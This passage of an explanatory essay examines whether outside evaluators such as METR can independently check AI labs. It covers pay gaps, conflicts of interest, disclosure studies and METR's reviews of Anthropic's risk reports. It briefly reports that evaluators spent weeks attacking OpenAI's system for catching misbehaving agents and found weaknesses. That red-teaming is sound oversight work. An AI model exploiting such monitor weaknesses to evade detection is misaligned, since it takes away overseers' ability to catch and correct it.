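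Full access would be a good signal of honesty, since a lab with something to hide would risk much more by granting it than an honest lab would. The right to cut passages and send the evaluators home reduces that risk for a dishonest lab. Sending them home would still carry some risk, though, because METR could tell the public.

On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI promised to do the same. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Three weeks of access is useful but falls well short of the continuing presence Altman promised.

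### Karpf's objection

Karpf thinks the labs will capture evaluators who have no legal power. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them, under threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay to apply for a job there sooner or later. Evaluators would either move into the industry or be "utterly outmatched". He expects the result to look like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

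METR may be able to narrow the pay gap, though it can't match Anthropic's shares. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, or roughly $2 million for each of its 35 or so employees, but it will need much of that for new staff and projects.

The Enron comparison partly works against Karpf, because American law required Enron to have its accounts audited and Arthur Andersen still failed. Enron chose Andersen and paid it about $52 million in 2000, around half of it for consulting. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very large client for Andersen's Houston office. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditors and limited the consulting they could sell to the companies they audit. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest when the factories stopped choosing and paying them. Both cases suggest that a law requiring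 evaluators would do little good if each lab could still pick its own.

Even supervisors with strong legal powers can become too friendly with the firms they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York branch of the Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work. He reported in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

### Gyges's doubts about METR

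SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, aims more directly at METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question with "No" and gives several reasons:

- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would force METR to withdraw.
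- METR has about 35 employees, and few of them evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands of employees.
- The free computing that METR accepts from the labs is worth millions of dollars.
- Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR grew. It also funded a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.
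- Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.

The last of these seems the most serious, because METR would still depend on Anthropic's permission even if it had better funding and no friends in the industry. The funding chain is weaker evidence, since Gyges concedes that nobody can prove the RAND money was meant for METR all along. Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a "malicious lie", since Amodei has asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. But METR lacks a bank regulator's powers, so the comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is.

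METR's policy is to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure is a weaker remedy than it sounds. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested $20.16 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 when they did. The guessers who knew allowed too little for the bias, so disclosure raised the average guess from $16.81 to $18.14. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would be a better check than disclosure alone.

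Formal standards may not solve the problem either. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in these conditions misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks no such document can deal with the prospect of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the lab, even without financial or personal ties to it.

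Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a different safeguard nine days after Gyges's article, writing in a personal capacity and without replying to Gyges directly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge for themselves. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. A lab would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator, because outsiders could spot poor work. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" is the right word for what evaluators do at present, since the labs' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

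### What METR has found at Anthropic

So far, METR doesn't appear to be simply captured by the labs it reviews. In May, METR (2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the dangers of AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR reviewed the same part of the August report in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

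METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but it made the estimate sound further below two than it was.

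The same assessment shows how much a lab can still withhold. Its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, whereas the October arrangement limited removals to fixed categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a good reason for a company worried about a race, but a company with something to hide could give the same explanation. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers could not judge the evidence for themselves, which Cotra wants them to be able to do.

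METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so letting it publish did the company little harm. The arrangement will face a harder test when an evaluator finds something that ought to stop a launch.
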